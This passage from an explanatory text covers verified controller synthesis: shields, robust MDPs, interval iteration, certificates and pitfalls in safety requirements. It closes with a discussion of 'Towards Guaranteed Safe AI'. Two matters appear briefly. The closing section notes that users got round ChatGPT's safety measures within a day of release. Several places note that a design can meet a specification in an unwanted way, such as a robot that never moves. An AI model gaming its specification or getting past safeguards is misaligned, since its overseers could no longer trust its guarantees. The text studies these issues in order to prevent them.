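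They also tried adding random POMDPs in step 4. On the drone benchmark, training became unstable, and the controllers' worst-case values were much lower. This supports using counterexamples, since the check in step 3 finds models that random selection is likely to miss.

### Retraining on simulated failures

If the environment is too complex for a model checker, engineers can run the policy in a simulator, collect the failures, and train on similar situations. They can start new training runs from a point shortly before each failure, or sample the conditions that led to it more often. This requires only a simulator and works for networks of any size.

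It is hard to know when to stop. If 3,000 independent runs of a fixed policy contain no failure, its failure probability in the simulator is below about 0.001 with 95% confidence, because a policy with a higher failure probability would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. A bound of one in a million requires about three million runs without a failure. The runs must also be new, because repeating the situations used for retraining shows only that the policy now handles those situations.

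A repair in one place can cause failures in another. In the sixth section's example, a system is equally likely to reach state u, where option A is safer, or state v, where option B is safer. A policy that always takes A fails with probability 0.3, and five out of six failures happen in v. Retraining on these failures teaches the network to take B in v. If the network then also takes B in u, its total failure probability is still 0.3. A test on the old failures would show a large improvement, because the failure rate in v has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1.

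Retraining a network can bring back an earlier mistake, because it changes weights that affect behaviour in many states. This can't happen in a program sketch, where a conflict permanently removes every design that contains it. Only a complete check of the final policy can guarantee that it meets the bound, and any later training requires a new check. Zhou and Li meet this requirement by returning only policies that have passed the model checker.

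### Extracting a small controller from a network

Verifying a recurrent network exactly is generally intractable, because its memory can take infinitely many values. Lexpop therefore replaces the network with the extracted controller, which has only a few memory states, so Storm can compute its value. This value applies only to the controller, so the engineer has to deploy the controller instead of the network.

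Hudák and colleagues tried two ways of extracting a finite-state controller from the neural network, both starting from recorded runs of the network. The first uses the established algorithm Alergia, which arranges the runs in a tree of histories and merges branches after which the network behaves similarly. The second trains another network to imitate the original, but limits its memory to a chosen number of states. Lexpop then feeds every combination of memory state and observation into the imitating network and records the probabilities of its actions and memory updates in a table.

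The following results are for single POMDPs. Lexpop had about 30 minutes for training and extraction, and SAYNT, the combined search from the section on limited observation, had 30 minutes for its own synthesis. Higher values are better, and costs are negative:

| Model | States | SAYNT | Lexpop's network (simulated) | Extracted controller (verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
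| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| Network 3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −7.70 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The extracted controllers in the table come from the second method and have only three memory states. They perform almost as well as the networks, and much better than SAYNT's controllers on the larger models, where SAYNT relied mainly on an initial memoryless policy that it could not improve. Lexpop was clearly worse than SAYNT on the rock-collecting task, where SAYNT benefits from knowing the exact model.

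Extraction can lose more performance when one controller has to work in many POMDPs. On one obstacle-avoidance benchmark, the gap between the network and the controller grew as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues removed the memory limit from the imitating network, it performed as well as the original, so the small number of memory states was responsible for the gap. More memory states might close it, but they also make verification slower.

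Lexpop also requires manual work that a search over controllers does not. The models' own rewards are often too rare for training, so Hudák and colleagues designed additional ones, in some cases separately for each model. The agent may do nothing if the reward for reaching the goal is too small, or ignore other costs if it is too large. Poorly chosen rewards can't invalidate the guarantee, because Storm evaluates the controller against the original requirement.

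### Writing a readable program for a robot

*Abstraction Refinement-Guided Program Synthesis for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces a single large network with a program that calls several smaller ones. Its tool, RoboScribe, takes demonstrations of a task and a test for whether the robot has completed it. RoboScribe starts with the coarsest plan, in which one network takes the robot from any state to the goal.

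For a robot arm lifting a block to a target, this network usually fails because it never learns to grasp the block. RoboScribe then compares states from the failed runs with the states just before success in the demonstrations. A decision tree finds a condition that separates them, such as "the gripper is within a certain distance of the block". This condition becomes an intermediate goal with its own network, and the distance provides a reward during training. If a step still fails, RoboScribe divides it again.

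When the same intermediate goals recur for several objects, RoboScribe writes a loop. To build a tower, the program must also place the blocks in the right order. RoboScribe learns from the demonstrations to choose a block that is not yet in place and has no unplaced block below its target position. The resulting program does not depend on the number of blocks.

With 50 demonstrations per task, RoboScribe needed between 2.2 and 5.6 refinements on average. On the lifting task, ten demonstrations were enough for a 99.8% success rate. RoboScribe ended with higher success rates than the four learning methods in the comparison, which made little progress on most of the harder tasks. Cui and colleagues left other program synthesis tools out of the comparison because these need predefined conditions and robot skills.

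This kind of refinement doesn't produce a proof, since RoboScribe accepts a program if enough sampled runs succeed. Its plan describes only what the robot should do, whereas the abstract model in CEGAR covers everything the real system can do. The robot's movements also depend on neural networks, each with two layers of 256 neurons, far larger than those that Vinzent and colleagues could verify. The program makes it easier to see which step failed, but some learned conditions are complicated, especially when they reflect mistakes by a badly trained network.

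### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A shield restricts the network's actions while the system runs, without changing the network. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed shielding in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). As Zhou and Li describe it, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at each decision, during training or in use.

If the system must never fail, a tool can compute the shield from an MDP. It starts with all states that are not failures and deletes every action that might lead out of this set. It then deletes every state that has no actions left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The system can never leave the remaining set, whichever of the remaining actions the network chooses. The guarantee therefore covers networks of any size and remains valid after retraining. Checking the largest network for the four-block task took about two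 hours, and the result applies only to that version of the network.

The guarantee is harder to obtain if every action carries some risk. In the retry system from the first section, the best policy fails with probability 0.4. Suppose the limit is 0.45 and the shield allows an action if the best choices afterwards would still meet the limit. Taking the gentle action once and the original one afterwards gives a failure probability of 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.4 = 0.42, so the shield allows the gentle action every time. But a network that always takes it fails with probability 0.5. To prevent this, the tool can compute the highest failure probability over all policies that the shield allows, and remove further actions if that probability is above the limit.

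A shield needs a correct model of everything that affects safety, and it needs access to the current state while the system runs. If the state is only partly observable, the shield must either allow only actions that are safe in every state the system could be in or track how likely each state is. Computing the shield also involves covering all safety-relevant states, including those the network would never visit. Checking the network also requires the model, but the check can ignore actions the network does not choose, and nothing has to run alongside the network afterwards.

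A shield can also reduce performance, since it may block an action even if the network would have chosen a safe action next. Training with the shield lets the network adapt to the restrictions, but the network is not trained on the consequences of blocked actions, so the shield has to stay active when the system is in use.

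## Judging what a synthesised design guarantees

When a tool reports that a controller is "verified, failure probability at most 0.10", the claim applies only to a mathematical model of the system. Before relying on it, an engineer should check whether the model's probabilities are accurate, whether the tool calculated correctly, and exactly what the requirement covers.

### Small errors in the model

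Suppose the controller must keep its probability of failure over 100 steps to at most 0.1, and the model assumes that each step fails independently with probability 0.001. The probability of at least one failure is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.095, so the controller meets the requirement. If the true probability per step is 0.0012, the total is 0.113 and the controller violates it. The limit is about 0.00105 per step, so the guarantee fails if the true probability is just over 5% higher than the model assumes.

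Measuring such a small probability takes a lot of data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a number of samples n that keeps the error below ε with confidence 1 − δ:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating 0.001 to within 0.0002 at 95% confidence takes about 46 million samples by this formula. It is so demanding because it allows for the variance of a fair coin, whereas a rare event varies much less. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance σ² into account:

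n = ln(2/δ) · (2σ² + 2ε/3) / ε².

With σ² ≈ 0.001, the result is roughly 200,000. The engineer needs a justified upper limit on the variance, because a guess that is too low makes the sample too small.

A margin of ±0.0002 is still too wide here, because an estimate of 0.001 would allow a true probability as high as 0.0012. Showing that the probability is below the limit of 0.00105 takes about three million samples. It may be easier to look for a design whose probability is further below the limit. If the estimate were 0.0008, 200,000 samples would be enough, because the top of the interval, 0.001, would meet the requirement.

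A result just under the threshold is a warning sign if the model's probabilities are round numbers with no stated source. A quick test is to increase each uncertain probability by 10% and rerun the model checker. In the example, this gives 0.104, so the claim fails the test.

### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

A more systematic solution is to calculate with a range for each probability. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the models used for this. A robust MDP contains a set of possible transition probabilities, and the tool computes the worst result for any of them. One common type, the interval MDP, has a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability.

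The data for the retry chain from the first section might show only that it fails with probability 0.18 to 0.22, tries again with probability 0.45 to 0.55 and ends safely with probability 0.25 to 0.35. To find the worst case, the tool first gives every transition its lower limit, which leaves 0.12 to distribute. It adds 0.04 to failure, the worst outcome, which brings it to its upper limit. The remaining 0.08 goes to the next worst outcome, another attempt. The worst-case probabilities are therefore 0.22, 0.53 and 0.25. The probability x of eventual failure satisfies x = 0.22 + 0.53x, so x is about 0.468. A claim of "at most 0.45" is true for the original probabilities, which give 0.4, but not for the whole range.

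For an MDP, the tool repeats this calculation for every action in each round of value iteration and picks the action with the best worst case. PRISM and Storm both offer such algorithms.

The ranges can come from data. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes a standard method, which computes a confidence interval for each transition's probability from the number of times the transition occurred. All the intervals must be correct at once, so the method divides the permitted error probability among them. With 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs a confidence of 99.995%. This raises ln(2/δ) in the formulas above from 3.7 to 10.6, so each estimate takes about three times as many samples.

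The resulting claim contains two probabilities, for example "with 95% confidence, the failure probability is at most 0.10". The remaining 5% is the risk that the data were misleading by chance, and the 0.10 is a limit on how likely the system itself is to fail. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) proves a guarantee of this form for models whose states consist of several variables, and notes that some earlier methods could not ensure a valid bound. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns an interval model from recorded data in the same way.

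An interval that starts at zero leaves open whether the transition exists. If a robot might have no way out of a state, then in the worst case it stays there forever and its expected time to the goal is infinite. An engineer who knows that the transition exists can replace the zero with a very small positive number.

### What robustness costs

Wider ranges lead to weaker guarantees and more cautious designs. Some of this caution is unnecessary when uncertain probabilities depend on one another. Suppose a system starts in state u or v with equal probability and fails with probability p in u and 1 − p in v, where p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Its total failure probability is 0.5 whatever p is. In an interval model, the two failure probabilities vary independently, so both can be 0.6, which makes the worst-case total 0.6.

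Models that include such dependencies are more accurate but harder to solve. For discounted rewards, Suilen and colleagues report that a tool can compute a policy's worst-case value in polynomial time if the uncertainty in each state is independent of the other states and any mixture of two possible sets of probabilities is also possible. With dependencies between states, computing this value is NP-hard, and the best policy may need memory and random choices. The worst-model search by Galesloot and colleagues preserves dependencies because each of its models is complete, but it covers only a finite set of models.

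The guarantee also depends on how the worst case is defined. In one of the survey's examples, two actions have the same unknown probability, between 0.1 and 0.9. The guaranteed expected reward is 55 if the worst case can differ between the actions, and 75 if it has to be the same for both.

Intervals do not help if the model leaves out a relevant event, because a missing transition has probability zero in every version of the model. The engineer should therefore compare the model with new data from the real system. A transition in the data that the model does not allow is clear evidence of a gap. A failure rate that rises over time, perhaps because a battery is ageing, suggests the states lack a variable.

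### A calculation that stops too early

In the first section, value iteration with a loose tolerance returned 0.375 instead of 0.4. A tighter tolerance does not solve this problem in general. Suppose a system fails with probability 0.0000005 in each step, ends safely with the same probability, and otherwise continues. Both endings are equally likely, so the failure probability is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and its first result is 0.0000005. A tool with a tolerance of 0.000001 stops there because the value changed by less than the tolerance, and it wrongly reports that the system meets the requirement "at most 0.10".

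Some tools compare the change with the current value instead. In this example, such a tool runs for about 700,000 rounds but still stops at 0.25. With either rule, the error can be arbitrarily large, whatever the tolerance (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025, *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*).

Interval iteration solves this by running a second calculation that starts at 1. For the retry chain, the lower values are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and the upper values are 0.7, 0.55, 0.475 and 0.4375. The true value is always between them, so four rounds are enough to prove "at most 0.45". For the slow system, the two values are still 0.37 apart after a million rounds, so the tool keeps going. The upper value can get stuck if a policy can stay in a cycle forever, so the tool merges such cycles before it starts.

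Even a method that is correct in theory can be published or implemented with errors. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for another reliable variant of value iteration has an omission that affects only one of 78 benchmark models. They also found that an existing implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards does not converge on some inputs. Rounding also causes errors, because the usual format for storing numbers on a computer cannot represent even 0.1 exactly.

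One implementation rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding errors can only widen the interval. Its correctness proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, covers everything from the mathematical definition to the low-level code. On 49 benchmarks with between one million and 100 million states, it was about as fast as the unverified versions. The proof does not cover the rest of the model checker, which reads the program and prepares the model. It also doesn't guarantee that the two bounds get close to each other, although they did in every test.

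### Exact arithmetic and certificates

Calculating with fractions avoids rounding. Hensel and colleagues describe how Storm can compute an approximate solution, look for a suitable fraction nearby, and test whether it solves the equations exactly. For the retry chain, an approximate solution of 0.3999999 leads Storm to try 2/5, which is exact because 1/5 + 1/2 · 2/5 = 2/5. If the test fails, Storm increases the precision and tries again. The main drawback is that the fractions can become very long.

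An engineer can also ask for a certificate, which removes the need to trust the tool that produced the result. Like the Farkas certificates in the third section, it lists values that a separate program can check state by state. For the retry chain, the value 0.45 proves the bound "at most 0.45", because 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.45 is 0.425, which is no higher than 0.45. The wrong result for the slow system fails the same test, because inserting 0.0000005 into the right-hand side of its equation gives almost twice that value.

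*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* presents a certificate checker that has been formally proved correct. In its experiments, Storm produced valid certificates for 396 benchmark problems, about nine in ten of those tested. Producing a certificate usually took at most twice as long as solving the problem without one when Storm used exact arithmetic, and typically 1.5 to 4 times as long when it used interval iteration. Ordinary rounding made many of the interval iteration certificates invalid until the tool rounded more carefully. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than ten million usually exceeded the 15-minute limit. The correctness proof does not cover the translation of the program into an MDP, so a mistake there can still lead to a valid certificate for the wrong model.

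Researchers are extending certificates to other kinds of requirement. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) covers several requirements at once, including ones on infinite runs. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) deals with games that involve both chance and an opponent.

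A result is doubtful if it differs from the threshold by less than the tool's precision, or if the solution method is unknown. Repeating the calculation with interval iteration or exact arithmetic may resolve the doubt. Any certificate must also be for the final design, because it no longer applies once the controller or the model changes.

### What "no design exists" covers

When a search returns a design, the engineer can verify it separately, regardless of how the search found it. The answer "no design exists" is harder to verify because it depends on every rejection during the search. One wrong bound or conflict might have removed the only correct design. Repeating the search with a different method, such as abstraction instead of conflicts, makes an undetected error less likely.

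A correct negative answer applies only to the given sketch and requirements, and an "optimal" design is only the best one in that sketch. In the example from the sixth section, giving states u and v separate holes instead of a shared one lowers the best failure probability from 0.3 to 0.1.

A claim about controllers with limited observation includes the size of their memory, as the maze in the seventh section shows. To rule out controllers of every memory size, the engineer needs a bound on all policies, which may be too loose to settle the question.

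A report that no design meets the specification is suspect if it does not state the sketch, the constraints and the memory limit. Good benchmark results do not make up for this omission, especially since many benchmarks use thresholds that no design can meet and so do not test how well a tool finds designs.

### Requirements that permit the wrong design

A guarantee that the failure probability is at most 0.10 is incomplete without a time limit. A controller that fails with probability 0.001 per step meets this bound over 100 steps, but its failure probability over 200 steps is 0.181.

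The claim should also specify whose choices it covers. If the environment makes some of the choices, a bound that holds only for the most favourable ones gives no guarantee when the environment chooses differently.

Separate results can also be misleading when combined. Suppose a tool shows that a robot can finish within its time limit and that it can stay within its energy limit. These results may come from two different policies, one that uses too much energy and one that takes too long, so they don't show that a single policy can meet both limits, as the engineer needs.

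A requirement that limits an average can still allow rare, severe failures. The power manager, for example, must lose at most one request per run on average. A manager that loses 1,000 requests in one run out of 1,000 and none in the others meets this requirement. If such a loss is unacceptable, the requirement has to limit its probability directly.

A design may also meet a requirement by avoiding its task, like the robot in the fifth section that prevents collisions by never moving. To detect this, the engineer can watch a few simulated runs and compute quantities that the requirement leaves out, such as the probability of completing the task and how long it takes. An action that the design never uses is worth investigating. For instance, a power manager might never put the device to sleep only because the model has the wrong wake-up time.

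### Extending the guarantees to general AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a family of approaches that would give comparable guarantees for AI systems acting in the open world. Each approach has three components. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification or an upper bound on the probability that it does. The AI system can remain a black box as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are safe.

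Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide this level of assurance. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Test results also depend on conditions staying the same. A self-driving car may drive a million miles without a problem, but other drivers may later behave more aggressively around it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude from such a test that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about three per million, as with the simulated runs in the previous section.

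Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. Physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of formal rules, and a proof would also need accurate data about the current state of the world. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimates that one kind of proposal would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The talk welcomes formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety, and predicts that developers who built only such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

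Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their replies is that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. This argument is sound, but the guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.905 for 100 steps and 0.368 for 1,000.

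Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. But a model that is good enough for planning might be a huge neural network that people cannot inspect and a verifier cannot process. Dalrymple and colleagues put a learned black-box simulator near the bottom of their scale of world models. The higher levels require models that human experts have fully audited, or that follow provably from the laws of physics. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

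Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because others can then examine and challenge them. But explicit assumptions can still be false, and a precise number can give a false impression of certainty if people forget the assumptions behind it.

People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a range of human behaviour and requiring the AI system to be safe for all of it. This resembles the worst-case choices in a robust MDP and has a similar drawback. If the range is too narrow, it may exclude what people actually do, and if it is too wide, perhaps no useful system can satisfy the specification.

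Writing the specification is a separate problem. It is easy to formalise "never enter this region" for a robot, but formalising "never give harmful advice" for a chatbot would require a detailed model of the consequences of advice and a definition of harm that covers disputed cases. Requiring that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful avoids the need to predict consequences, but the verifier then needs a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using simpler substitutes for such concepts, or letting AI systems write specifications in parts that people can audit. A system could satisfy a substitute in an unwanted way, as it could with any requirement.

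Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that, under their formal definitions, a system cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human capability. These definitions are very strict, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a bound on the probability of a violation, so the proof does not directly rule out their proposal.

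### What researchers had shown by 2026

By 2026, the methods in the previous sections had provided guarantees of this kind for much smaller problems. Examples are the small networks that Vinzent and colleagues checked, the low-dimensional control tasks in *Training with Hard Constraints*, and the controllers that Hudák and colleagues extracted from neural networks. In each case, the researchers had a complete mathematical model of the environment and a requirement that was easy to state formally.

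These results show that a verifier can work when a world model and a specification already exist. Critics mainly question how to obtain these for a general AI system, and the results do not address this.

Guarantees for limited parts of a larger system are more realistic. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers already write suitable models and specifications for aircraft controllers, and that they can combine precise models of a system's machinery with weaker models of its social surroundings. If an AI system operates a machine, for example, engineers could verify a shield that blocks dangerous commands. The shield would limit physical accidents with that machine but would not stop the AI system from giving its operators harmful advice.
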